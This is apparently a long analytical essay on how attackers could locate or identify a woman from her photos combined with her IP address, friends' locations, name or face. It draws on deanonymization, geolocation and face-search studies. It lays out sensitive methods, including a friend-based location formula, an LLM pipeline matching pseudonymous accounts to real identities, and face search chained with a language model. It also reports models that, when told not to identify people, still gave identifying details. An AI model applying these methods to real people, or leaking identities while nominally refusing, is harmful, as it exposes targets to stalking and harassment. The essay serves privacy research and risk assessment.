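A platform receives the IP address of everyone who connects to it, and usually keeps a record. The owner of any other website can also see its visitors' addresses. A woman's public profile doesn't show her IP address, so a stranger would have to get her to connect to something he controls, or get the address from someone who already has it.

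Her internet provider is in a much stronger position than any of them because it knows which customer was using an address at a given time, and it has that customer's name and street address. A court can order the provider to hand these over. An investigator with a court order can therefore use the IP address to find her home, while a stranger with a database can use it to find a town. A threat model leaves out this difference if it specifies only that the attacker "has the IP address".

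Providers reassign IP addresses, so an address from last year may now belong to another household. IP geolocation databases also go out of date. Backstrom, Sun and Marlow (2010), in *Find Me If You Can*, report that the accuracy of one leading service fell by about 1.5% a month without updates.

A VPN sends a user's traffic through another company's server, so websites receive the server's address instead of hers. A database then locates the server, which may be in another country. The VPN company can still see where the connection came from, and the user's account may give her away in other ways. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, to exclude likely VPNs and shared connections, so their results don't show how accurately the databases locate VPN users. A VPN also doesn't change what a photo shows, so a user who hides her address can still reveal her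 location by posting the view from her balcony.

Mobile networks make a user's location harder to pin down, even if the user does nothing to hide it. Operators often have many customers share one address, and those customers may be spread over a large region. Nabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the address ranges on mobile networks spanned more than 100 km. All four databases did about equally badly on mobile connections, which suggests that the problem lies in how operators assign addresses. Buying a better database wouldn't help the attacker much, since the paid version of IP2Location had the same median error on mobile networks as the free one, 186 km.

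### Location from friends

Most people have more friends nearby than far away, so an attacker who knows where a woman's friends live can estimate where she lives. Backstrom and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, measured this with about 3.5 million US users who had entered a usable home address. Of these users, 2.9 million had at least one friend who had also entered one, and they averaged ten such friends.

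The researchers counted how often pairs of users at each distance were friends, and fitted a curve:

p(d) = 0.0019 × (d + 0.196)^(−1.05)

Here d is the distance in miles and p is the probability of friendship. Two users a mile apart had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of being friends. The chance was about 1 in 6,000 at ten miles and about 1 in 66,000 at a hundred miles. Beyond the first mile or so, doubling the distance roughly halves the chance.

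Turning the curve round gives a way to find someone. For each place she might live, the method asks how likely it is that a person living there would have exactly her friends:

Likelihood of a place = product of p(d) over her friends × product of (1 − p(d)) over everyone else

Suppose she has three friends around Sacramento and one in San Diego, about 470 miles away. One of these friendships is long-distance if she lives in Sacramento, and three are if she lives in San Diego. If local friends are about ten miles away, then by the curve, a long-distance friendship is about 56 times less likely than a local one. Living in Sacramento would mean two fewer long-distance friendships, so she is about 56 × 56, or some 3,100, times more likely to live there than in San Diego.

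Averaging the friends' coordinates would do much worse. In an example from Backstrom and colleagues, a user has ten friends in San Francisco and one in New York, and averaging would put the user somewhere in Nevada. The second product in the formula covers all the people the target isn't friends with, and mostly breaks ties.

The most likely place is almost always a friend's home, so the method checks only those homes to save time. Its answer is therefore usually someone else's address, which can identify the target's part of town but not her house, unless she lives with that friend.

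The figure of 3,100 also exaggerates how sure the attacker should be, because the formula treats each friendship as independent evidence. If the three Sacramento friends all went to school with her, their locations show where she grew up, and she may have moved to San Diego since. Backstrom and colleagues suggest giving newer friendships more weight, but left that for later work.

### The comparison with IP addresses

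For users with 16 or more located friends, the method placed 67.5% within 25 miles of the address they had given. Using a randomly chosen friend's address placed 46.3% of users within 25 miles, and an IP database placed 57.2%. Giving extra weight to people who had recently communicated or viewed each other's profiles raised the best figure to 69.1%.

The 67.5% covers only well-connected users, while the 57.2% seems to cover everyone. Across all 2.9 million users, the IP database was slightly ahead at 50 miles, with 68.4% against 67.6%. The researchers recommended using friends for anyone with at least five located friends and the IP address for everyone else.

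An outside attacker would also know fewer of the friends' addresses than Facebook did. In a more realistic test, the researchers hid 75% of the addresses and tried to recover them from the rest. The method placed 51.3% of users within 25 miles of their actual address. Feeding its guesses back in as if they were known addresses raised this to 57.4% by the third round, about the same as the IP database's accuracy in the main test.

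The users who shared an address weren't typical either. They had a median of 105 friends, compared with 47 for US users overall, so the method had more data to use. IP databases may also have improved since 2010. If their median error on fixed lines is now 16 km or less, they place at least half of such users to within ten miles, but Nabi and colleagues tested different people on different connections. Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook comparison with current databases.

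### Twitter, and what happened when platforms closed their data

Researchers outside Twitter could try the idea on its data, because most of it was public. Compton, Jurgens and Allen (2014), in *Geotagging One Hundred Million Twitter Accounts with Total Variation Minimization*, estimated locations for 101,846,236 users with a median error of 6.38 km. Their method estimates all the locations at once, choosing ones that keep connected users close together overall. It also measures how scattered each user's friends are, and treats an estimate as less reliable if the friends live all over the world. They could only check the estimates for users whose location they already knew, and people who share their location may differ from people who don't.

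A connection on Twitter is also weaker evidence than a friendship on Facebook. As Zheng, Han and Sun (2017) note in *A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter*, users can follow celebrities who never follow them back, and two distant strangers may follow each other by chance. Real-life friends tend to mention each other often, so mentions can be a better guide than the list of followers.

The attacker can do better if the profile contains more than friends. Han, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Are You Really Hidden?*, used data from 371,913 Facebook users to try to predict the current city of users who had hidden it. Their predictions were right 90% of the time for people who showed their home town, work and education. Knowing only someone's employer may not be enough, since a Google employee might live in California, Beijing or Paris, but a few friends in Paris would show that it's Paris.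 Han and colleagues cite a finding that 63% of Facebook users let anyone see their list of friends, though that figure is more than ten years old.

Collecting such data in bulk has since become harder. Facebook stopped giving outside apps full lists of their users' friends in 2015, and Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023. Researchers still use friends' locations, but in smaller studies and often as a last resort. For *Not in My Backyard* (2025), Karr, Herbst and colleagues needed to locate people who posted about homelessness on X, but only 81 of 16,472 posts had GPS coordinates. They combined several methods, using the most common location among a user's friends as a fallback, and located about 80% of the users in a 2025 sample.

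Friends were much less useful for locating users on Truth Social. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours, assigned about a third of 190,445 users to a US state. Only 4.44% of all users were assigned a state based on their friends, and those guesses were given a confidence score of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for locations in the account's metadata. This is a poor result because the study only tried to identify users' states, while the method had once placed Twitter users within a few kilometres.

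These changes mostly hinder an attacker who wants to locate millions of people. An attacker who wants to locate one woman doesn't need an API or a formula. If her list of friends is public, he can open their profiles and see, for example, that eleven of them live in Sacramento.

### What a photo adds once the area is known

If the attacker already knows roughly where the target is, a model's answer about her photo tells him less. Information theory has a rule for dividing up the credit, called the chain rule:

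I(L; Z, K) = I(L; K) + I(L; Z | K)

L is the location, Z is the model's answer and K is the auxiliary information. The left side is everything the attacker learns about L from Z and K together. The first term on the right is what he learns from K alone, and the second is what Z adds once he has K.

Suppose the attacker correctly learns from K that the target is within 25 miles of a certain point. The table counts bits as the GLARE score does, starting from all the land on Earth.

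| What the attacker knows | Area left to search | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 148 million km² | 0 |
| Within 25 miles of a point | about 5,085 km² | 14.8 |
| Photo answer with a typical error of 7 km | about 154 km² | 19.9 |
| Precise geolocation (within 1,850 feet) | about 1 km² | 27.1 |

The 7 km is GPT-5's typical error in DoxBench, a blend of its median and mean errors. An attacker who starts with nothing gets 19.9 bits from an answer with that error. One who already has the 25-mile disc gets only about five bits, because the answer narrows his search area from 5,085 square kilometres to 154. Both end up with a search area of the same size, but the second attacker got about three-quarters of his information from K.

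The rule also applies in the other order. If the attacker gets the photo first, it provides the full 19.9 bits, and the disc adds nothing because the photo's smaller circle lies inside it. The bits they share can't be credited to either source alone, so a photo's risk depends on which source the attacker already has.

How much information K gives depends on its quality. A mobile IP address with a typical error of 190 km gives about 10.4 bits, and the photo adds another 9.5. A broadband address accurate to within 8 km gives about 19.5 bits, almost as much as the photo. In that case the two circles would probably overlap only partly, and the overlap could be smaller than either circle. A calculation that assumes one circle lies entirely inside the other therefore understates what the attacker gains from having both.

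Assuming that the disc is correct makes K look better than it is. Even for the well-connected Facebook users, a friend list gave the wrong 25-mile disc about a third of the time. If a miss meant the user could be anywhere on Earth's land, the list would provide about 9.1 bits instead of 14.8. The true value lies between the two, because the missed users were still in the United States.

Even so, much of the minimal-information attacker's score comes from finding a coarse location that a stronger attacker already knows. With one guess per photo, GPT-5's GLARE score is 16.3 bits if the attacker starts from the whole Earth, but the same formula gives 4.7 bits if the attacker starts from a 25-mile disc that contains the true location.

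The change can also reverse the ranking of models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 12.2 bits to o4-mini's 11.1, mainly because it answered more often. Once the attacker knows the disc, o4-mini's score drops to about 3.1 bits and Llama's falls below zero. Real information can't be negative, but the formula breaks down here because Llama's typical errors cover an area about three times as large as the disc. Llama's answers still have some value, since it placed about 7.5% of the photos within 1,850 feet, but o4-mini placed 12%, so an attacker who knows the area would do better with o4-mini.

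The photo can still harm someone whose rough location is already known. Getting from the disc to precise geolocation takes about 12.3 more bits, and the photo supplies five of them. Those five are more useful to a stalker than the first 14.8, which only narrow the search to a metropolitan area, too large for him to watch. He would still have to search about 150 areas of one square kilometre. A typical IP database couldn't narrow the search much further, so the next clue would probably have to come from another photo, a caption or a person who knows the target.

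### Three kinds of location

The chain rule requires L to mean the same thing throughout, but the three sources don't quite measure the same place. A photo shows where the camera was, an IP address identifies the connection someone used to go online, and friends mostly indicate where a person lives or used to live. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction for Twitter, separating a user's home from where she posts and the places she mentions.

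The difference is large on platforms that people use for travel pictures. *Choosing the right home location definition method for the given dataset* (Bojic, Massaro and colleagues, 2015) compared geotagged Flickr photos with bank card payments in Spain. The spread of each person's recorded locations around their centre averaged 83 km on Flickr and 54 km for card payments, and it exceeded 100 km for 30% of Flickr users and 20% of card users. The paper concludes that Flickr more often captures people travelling than people near home.

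If a woman from Sacramento posts a photo from Lisbon, an attacker can correctly infer from her friends that she lives in California and from the photo that it was taken in Portugal. If he assumes the photo was taken near Sacramento, he will reject a good estimate of its location, and if he assumes she lives where it was taken, he will look for her home on the wrong continent. By comparing the two locations, however, he can infer that she is probably away from home.

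### Photos and account data in the same test

The closest test of combining photos with a list of friends is more than a decade old and used videos. *Retrieving Geo-Location of Videos with a Divide & Conquer Hierarchical Multimodal Approach* (Trevisiol, Jégou and colleagues, 2013) tried to locate 4,182 Flickr videos. The system first used the tags, then the places where the user had taken earlier pictures. If there were no earlier pictures, it used the locations of the user's contacts, trying family first, then friends, then other contacts. It then used the home town on the user's profile, and finally the contents of the video.

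Contacts clearly helped. Visual matching did poorly, and was only slightly more accurate to within 1 km or 10 km than guessing one fixed location for every video. The researchers attributed this to the many indoor scenes. A current vision-language model would presumably do far better and might deserve first place.

We still can't fill in the chain rule from this test, because the system moved to the next source only when an earlier one gave no answer. It never combined a user's contacts with the picture, so the test didn't measure how much one added to the other. Trevisiol and colleagues also had no IP addresses.

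No published study seems to have measured how much it helps a current vision-language model to have a person's IP address or her friends' locations along with her photos. Recent work on photos, such as *Hiding in Plain Sight* from September 2026, still excludes IP addresses. The five bits in the worked example are therefore calculated from separate experiments.

A real test could come out higher for two reasons. First, an attacker with rough knowledge can spot bad guesses. In the GeoTrace test, some of Gemini-3-Flash's answers were in the wrong country or on the wrong continent. An attacker with an IP address that reveals only the country would catch many of those and could ask again.

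The second is that the calculation takes the model's answer as fixed. If the model is told that the photo comes from Sacramento, it no longer has to choose between California and Spain, and can use the street lamps to narrow down the district. Its answer might then be much better than its answer without that information. Testing this would mean running the same photos with no auxiliary information, with an IP-based location, with friends' locations and with both, and counting how many more guesses fall within 1,850 feet.

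## Adding an identity

An attacker who has only a woman's IP address or list of friends has to infer where she lives, but one who has her full name may be able to look up her address.

Some identity attackers, such as a former colleague, already know the target's name and want to find a place, such as the target's new address. Others are strangers who come across a selfie and try to get from a face and a username to a name. The minimal-information attacker belongs to the second group, because by definition he doesn't know the name. If he gets it from the photo, he can do most of what the former colleague can.

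### Starting with a name

*I-XRAY*, Nguyen and Ardayfio's statement about the smart glasses they built as Harvard students in 2024, says that a name is often enough to find someone's home address, phone number and relatives. American people-search websites compile these details from public records and other sources. An employer's staff page may reveal the office where the target spends weekdays, and other accounts in the target's name may show where they go in the evenings.

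A people-search lookup fails differently from a model's location guess. A guess that misses by a few kilometres still gives an attacker a rough area to search, whereas a people-search site returns a street address that may be correct, out of date or somebody else's. Often the attacker's main problem is that several people share the name.

Suppose 30 women in the United States have the target's name, and each lives in a different metropolitan area. A model that recognises the area in the target's photo provides the roughly five bits of information needed to pick her out. Models often guess to within 25 km, which is too coarse to find a house but would usually distinguish a woman in Sacramento from her namesake in Boston. Such a rough location is less useful if the attacker has the target's IP address, but more useful if they have her name, because they need the area to choose between the namesakes'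 addresses. No published test seems to have measured how well combining a name with a photo's location works. It would work less well on people who have just moved or who live in countries without sites that list addresses by name.

An attacker who has a person's name can also use it to find her pseudonymous accounts and any photos she posts there. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew the correct matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. Before the test, a language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.

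The attack has four stages. A model summarises what each forum user has revealed about their life. A search finds the 100 summaries closest in meaning to the LinkedIn profile, and a reasoning step chooses one candidate or none. Finally, a model rates its confidence in the match, so the attacker can ignore doubtful matches. A stricter confidence cut-off raises precision (the share of the attacker's answers that are right) and lowers recall (the share of people the attacker finds).

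At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, or about 445 of the 987 people. An older method, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, had a recall of 0.1%, or one person. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step, since recall with the search alone was only 4.4%.

The test assumed that everyone the attacker looked for had an account in the pool. A stalker doesn't know whether his target uses the forum, and if she doesn't, any match he gets is wrong. Enlarging the pool from 1,000 candidates to all 89,000 lowered recall at 90% precision only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

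The attack worked much better on people who had written more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the attack found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A list of films narrows the candidates in the same way as the tram, the canal and the Thursday market, though few people would think of it as identifying.

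### Starting with a pseudonym

Lermen and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from an unnamed profile to a real person. The three main studies of this kind of attack, including theirs, use text rather than photos, so we can't use their success rates to estimate how often a model could name the woman in a selfie. Sun and colleagues do include images in their re-identification tasks, but the people are invented, so no search could find them.

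The researchers took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed web addresses, usernames and similar identifiers, but kept details such as institutions and interests. A model with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess about the rest, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. This is far more than GeoTrace costs per photo, but still cheap compared with hours of an investigator's time.

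Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". Somebody who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and probably writes more freely about their job than a person with a reason to stay anonymous. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was trying to hide.

They argue that this bias inflates recall but shouldn't affect how often the attack names the wrong person. Even if that is right, the 90% precision wouldn't hold for harder targets. The agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the profiles. If it also misidentified about 7% of typical accounts but correctly identified only 10%, fewer than six in ten of its names would be right. An attacker who trusted the 90% figure would accuse or harass many of the wrong people.

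Li tried to identify interview subjects who really were unnamed. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, and had redacted some details. Li found 24 scientists who mentioned published work, and a model with web search matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A match narrows the search to the publication's authors, which means one person for a thesis but five candidates for a paper with five authors.

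The six matches are a quarter of the 24 but only about 5% of the scientists, and later work on the full collection found similarly low rates. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports 43 matches among all 1,250 interviews (3.4%) that held up over repeated runs. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) counts 53 with verifiable evidence. The exact numbers are uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against a list of names. The danger for the people affected is better established. After software removed named entities from those 53 interviews, attacking models could still identify between 26 and 40 of them, because a job description and an unusual project can be as distinctive as a name.

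The number could also rise even if the interviews stayed the same. In one of Li's near misses, the scientist's project still seemed to be under review at a journal. The model found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors, and identifying the scientist would be easier once the new paper came out. Photos carry the same risk, since a face that matches nothing online today may match a staff page next year.

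### What web search adds

Researchers can't tell how many people an attack has missed unless they know the true identities. Wen and Li therefore built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 invented interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. A model wrote each interview from facts on websites the person had linked to, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The attacking models could search the web, but the test blocked results from the Reddit forum where the people had introduced themselves.

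Four models were tested both with and without search. With search, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five best attackers, which each named the right person in 47% to 48.3% of interviews. Without search, those two models and a third open-weight one, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, did so in 15% to 28%. Search added between about 19 and 33 percentage points for Kimi and GLM. The weaker GPT-4.1 Mini relied more on search. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, its accuracy was 11.2% without search and 42.0% with it.

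Search also gave the attacker more answers that he could trust. Kimi K3 correctly named 39.4% of the people with high confidence when it could search, and 12.3% when it couldn't. Its confident answers were right more than 93% of the time without search, and about as often with it. The attacker can therefore use the model's confidence to judge which answers are right, which he has no tested way to do in photo geolocation. But this depends on the model, because DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%.

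The search logs show that in about half of Kimi K3's successes, the model had put the person's name into a query before any search result mentioned it. When Wen and Li repeated those interviews with search switched off, Kimi still named 81% of the people, compared with only 25% in the cases where it had first seen the name in a search result. Kimi sometimes found the person through search and sometimes only confirmed a name it already had.

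This complicates the idea of an attacker who knows nothing about the target, because the model may have learned facts about that person in training. Turning off web search doesn't remove those facts, whether or not search counts as auxiliary information. Unlike general knowledge, these facts help only with the person they describe, and a threat model that allows "any leading model" allows them too.

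Most people who post selfies are probably at little risk from what a model memorized in training. The people in AgentDoxx included journalists, film-makers and company founders who had invited strangers to ask them questions, and the training data may have included those conversations. The clues in the interviews also came from web pages, so a search could probably find matching pages. Wen and Li say their results don't estimate the risk to the general population.

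Even within this group, the risk varied widely by job. Counting only confident answers, the average attacker found 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research topic and publications are all in public indexes, and together they often fit only one person. An actor may be better known to the public but harder to identify from a description, because dozens of people can share each of her credits.

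### Starting with a face

An attacker can find a name more directly from a photo of a face. Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, describes PimEyes as a website that scrapes images from the internet to identify people for a fee. PimEyes compares an uploaded face with those images and returns pages where the same person seems to appear. A staff directory or local news story among those pages may give the person's name.

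Nguyen and Ardayfio combined this kind of search with a language model. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* first reported the project, which used Ray-Ban glasses with a built-in camera. The system detected faces in the video, sent them to PimEyes, and had the language model read the resulting pages to work out the person's name and occupation. It then looked up the name on a people-search site. The glasses cost about $300 and a basic face search subscription about $30 a month, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*.

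The students told The New York Times that the process took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried, though their video makes it look instant and reliable. The Star carried the report as *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard* (2024). The coding took four days. One man they approached at a station near Harvard had worked as a journalist, and Nguyen greeted him by mentioning his articles, but the man's name was wrong in the video's captions.

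The one-third figure is a rough estimate from a demonstration, not a measured success rate. The reports don't give the number of people the students tried or how often the addresses were correct. People around a university may also have more captioned pictures online than most. But a posted selfie is often sharper and better lit than a frame of video taken in the street, so it might be easier to match. The glasses hardly matter, since the method would work with any camera or phone, as Meta's spokesman pointed out.

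The demonstration shows that an attacker who starts without the target's identity, as the threat model assumes, can soon learn it if the photo shows her face and a named picture of her exists elsewhere. Face search also changes which photos are risky. A selfie against a blank wall gives a geolocation model almost nothing to work with, but a face search could still identify the person and lead the attacker to her home address. A photo of an empty garden contains no face to search for, but a geolocation model might still locate it.

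The companies that run these services can restrict them. PimEyes's chief executive told The New York Times that the company cut off the students' access because they had uploaded photos of people without their consent. Henkel and Kremer (2024) report in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that PimEyes had also blocked access from 27 countries, citing the danger that governments would target dissidents. They also cite reports that people had used it to stalk women and girls. The students lost their access after their project became news, so their case is weak evidence of whether the company would notice a user who searched for one victim and attracted no publicity.

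Face search needs a reasonably complete face, and AI tools meant to fill in the missing part can mislead. After a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online used the chatbot Grok to "remove" the mask. The resulting face led them to name the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with the shooting. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) tested such tools partly because of this case. The model has no image of what is under the mask, so it generates a plausible mouth and chin.

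Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Gemini remove medical masks from photos of 91 US senators, then used face recognition software to compare the results with official portraits. With the software set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100, it failed to match 8.1% of the reconstructed faces to the right senator. At this setting, a search through a million strangers' faces would return about 10,000 false matches. With a limit of one false match in a million, the software missed 52.3% of the reconstructed faces. It missed almost none when it compared two ordinary photos of the same person.

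### What model providers refuse to do with faces

Some AI companies don't let their models identify people by their faces. *Vision*, Anthropic's current guide to using images with Claude, says that Claude can't be used to name people in pictures and refuses to do so. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its first GPT-4 model with vision refused such requests more than 98% of the time in internal tests, which covered private individuals as well as celebrities and politicians.

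Other companies have been more permissive, at least with famous people. In July 2025 Max Woolf, who writes the blog minimaxir (2025), gave six models a photo of Barack Obama. Models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named him, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined. None of the six named Woolf from his own profile picture, although it appears in Google Images results for his name.

Woolf's result is mildly reassuring for people who aren't famous, but it comes from one photo of one man. His instructions also asked only for "notable" people, so a model that recognised him could have left him out. A better reason to expect models to do badly with ordinary faces is that a model working from memory needs to have seen many captioned pictures of someone, whereas a face search engine needs only one. OpenAI drew this distinction in 2023, saying that its technology could recognise public figures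 but didn't match faces against the internet as PimEyes does, according to Biometric Update.

A model's refusal to recognise faces therefore protects celebrities more than it protects a stranger in a selfie, whom the model probably couldn't have named anyway. With the students' glasses, PimEyes matched the face and the language model only read web pages, which looks much like ordinary research.

A person may also be easy to find from an answer that withholds their name. When Wen and Li told their attacking models not to identify anyone, 58% of the answers that gave no name still described the person's distinguishing details. One answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named the two institutions where the person worked.

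## What a result with a weak attacker proves

The DoxBench attacker doesn't have the target's name, captions, other posts, IP address or list of friends, though a real attacker may well have some of these. Luo and colleagues call this threat model both "realistic" and a "baseline scenario", which are separate justifications. A baseline is useful because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the weak attacker's success rate is a minimum. Realism matters because many more people can carry out an attack that needs little knowledge, skill or money. Both arguments support warnings about photos much better than they support reassurance.

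### Why success carries over to stronger attackers

With a single guess from GPT-5, a stranger could locate about 17 of every 100 DoxBench photos to within 1,850 feet. A former colleague with the same photos and model, who also knew which town each person lived in, could ignore the towns and locate the same 17. He would locate more if knowing the towns helped, so about 17 is a lower bound on what he can achieve.

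The same reasoning works for any extra information. Let X be what the weak attacker sees, including the model's answer, and let K be the auxiliary information. An attack is a rule for turning what the attacker sees into a guess, and the guess succeeds if it lands close enough to the true location. V(X) is the best success rate that any rule using only X can reach, and V(X, K) is the best that any rule using both can reach. An attacker who has K can still use every rule that ignores it. He therefore chooses from all the weak attacker's rules plus some others, and the best choice from a longer list can't be worse than the best from a shorter one. A test tries only one rule, which may not be the best, so apart from sampling error:

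measured success rate ≤ V(X) ≤ V(X, K)

Luo and colleagues go further, saying that auxiliary information "would certainly amplify" the leak. The proof shows only that it wouldn't reduce the leak for an ideal attacker. If a photo shows a street sign and a house number, knowing the town may add very little. The paper doesn't test the claim either. Its closest experiment is GeoMiner, in which one model passes clues to another. For photos that the models had already answered, GeoMiner raised the share of precise single guesses by an average of 6.4 percentage points over asking one model to reason through the clues. But those clues came from the photo itself, so the experiment tested a better way of reading X, not the effect of adding K.

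The inequality holds on average but can fail for individual photos. Suppose a woman posts 100 photos, 90 from Sacramento and ten from Lisbon, and a model picks the right city for 80% of the photos from each place. It will label eight of the Lisbon photos "Lisbon", but also 18 of the Sacramento ones. An attacker who knows how she splits her time therefore does best by guessing Sacramento every time. This raises his overall success rate from 80% to 90%, but lowers it from 80% to zero for the Lisbon photos.

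A result with a weak attacker sets a minimum for what a stronger attacker can do only if the stronger one has everything the weak one has. A former husband may know the target's name and employer but be unable to see her photos because she has blocked him, so the DoxBench results don't set a minimum for him. They also don't show how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

Researchers who want a lower bound have to avoid accidentally helping the attacker. If they keep the closest of several answers, as the first version of DoxBench did, or use photos from the models' training data, the measured rate can exceed what a real stranger would achieve and is then no longer a lower bound. Leaving out web search, as most of the DoxBench tests did, is harmless by comparison because it probably just lowers the bound.

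What a result proves also depends on how privacy is measured. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (Wagner and Eckhoff, 2018) surveys more than eighty privacy measures and suggests that a good one should be monotone, meaning that it never shows more privacy as the attacker gets stronger. The best achievable success rate meets this condition. The GLARE score can fail it because, by the chain rule, a photo adds fewer bits once the attacker knows the target's rough area, even though the target is no safer.

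### When extra information makes an attacker worse

The ideal attacker knows how far to trust K, but a real one often doesn't. Suppose the woman now spends half her time in Lisbon, but the attacker still believes that 90% of her photos come from Sacramento. He guesses Sacramento every time and is right for 50% of her photos. A stranger who knows nothing about her and accepts the model's answers is right for 80%. An out-of-date home town or the IP address of a VPN server can mislead an attacker in this way.

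Using an AI model makes bad information harder to ignore. An attacker can disregard a rumour about where the target lives, but once he has typed it into the prompt, it may affect what the model infers from the street lamps in a photo. Luo and colleagues didn't test wrong hints, so the size of this effect on their photos is unknown.

Their results do show that more input can make a model perform worse. They took photos for which Claude Opus 4 had already given usable answers with three guesses allowed, and added an instruction to reason through the clues first. The model then gave usable answers for only 70% of them. Its median error fell from 11.2 km to 4.0 km, but the share of photos with a guess within 1,850 feet also fell, from 18.9% to 18.3%. Web search also made GPT-5-mini slightly worse at finding the right city in the GeoTrace tests. These tests changed the instructions and tools rather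 than adding facts about a target, so they are only indirect evidence about hints. A name in the prompt could also hurt performance if it made a model more likely to refuse.

A slightly weaker version of the lower bound still holds if the stronger attacker gets one more guess than the weak one. He can make the weak attacker's guess and add another based on what he knows, so a bad hint wastes the extra guess but can't push his success rate below the weak attacker's. A stalker who can check two addresses has this extra guess. When the attacker gets only one guess, like a fraudster who sends each target a single email, researchers have to measure the effect of a doubtful hint.

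### The argument from realism

The realism argument is about how many people could carry out an attack. Suppose 20 people know enough about a woman to find her with a method that works 90% of the time. If one in a thousand of them would try, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.018. Suppose also that a million strangers can see her photo, one in a million would try, and their method works 17% of the time. The expected number is then 0.17, about nine times as many. But if one in a hundred of the people who know her would try, the two risks are about equal. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for photo attacks, so a large pool of possible attackers doesn't prove that strangers are the greater danger.

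Some survey evidence suggests that security researchers assume attackers have more access than they usually do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks, including poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. All six attacks could work in practice, but research was "often too generous with the attacker". For example, most of the poisoning papers let the attacker alter 10 to 30% of the training data, while fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.

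The survey also shows that an attack is relevant to more systems when it assumes less access. Evasion attacks alter an input so that a model misjudges it. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, in which the attacker can inspect the model. When Grosse and colleagues dropped that requirement, the figure rose to 34.6%.

This supports the assumption of a minimal-information attacker only by analogy, because the six attacks target models and their training data, and the respondents were describing their own companies' systems. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real threats may be greater than the survey suggests. The kind of access they found to be scarce is easy to get in photo attacks, since anyone can send a picture to a chatbot.

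For photos, what the attacker knows about the person matters more, and many potential attackers already know something about their target. Ena Matsuoka's attacker knew who she was before he studied her selfies. The minimal-information attacker is a realistic model of a fraudster working through a thousand strangers' accounts, but a poor model of a former partner. Researchers who choose this attacker for realism should say which crime they are modeling.

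### Why failure proves much less

The lower bound does not limit how high the risk can be. If a woman posts a photo that shows only her red front door, a geolocation model would probably fail to locate it, and a test would record that failure. But a man who has heard which street she moved to can find her home by walking along it until he sees the only red door.

Wagner and Eckhoff write that testing a privacy protection against a weak attacker "can lead to an overestimation of privacy". They add that two protections are comparable only if researchers test them against the same attacker. If one photo-editing tool cuts an attacker's success to 5% when he sees only the picture, and another cuts it to 10% when he also reads the captions, the second may well be better.

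If a weak attacker failed on all 500 photos in a random sample, his true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That would mean up to 6,000 successes across a million similar photos. This limit applies only to the attacker tested.

Average results can also hide severe harm to one person. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attaxonomy* that protection against an attacker who knows only general patterns in a dataset doesn't imply protection against one who knows every other record. Their example is a program that publishes nothing unless every record but one consists entirely of zeros, in which case it publishes the remaining record in full. This almost never happens with random records, so an attacker who knows only general patterns gains almost nothing on average.

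Under the European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an identification technique can also count as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker must be confident enough in the answer to act on it. In one of the board's examples, someone correctly infers a single employee's salary but can't tell which employee it belongs to, so the technique doesn't count as effective. A photo attacker who can't check a model's answers has the same difficulty.

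### Separate releases and differential privacy

A dataset can pass a privacy test on its own and fail when somebody else publishes another. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals that publish patient records with names removed and ages and postal codes made less precise. Alice's employer knows her age and postal code, and that she recently visited both hospitals. Four records in the first hospital's data could be hers, and six in the second's. Only one diagnosis, AIDS, appears in both groups, so the employer learns that she has AIDS.

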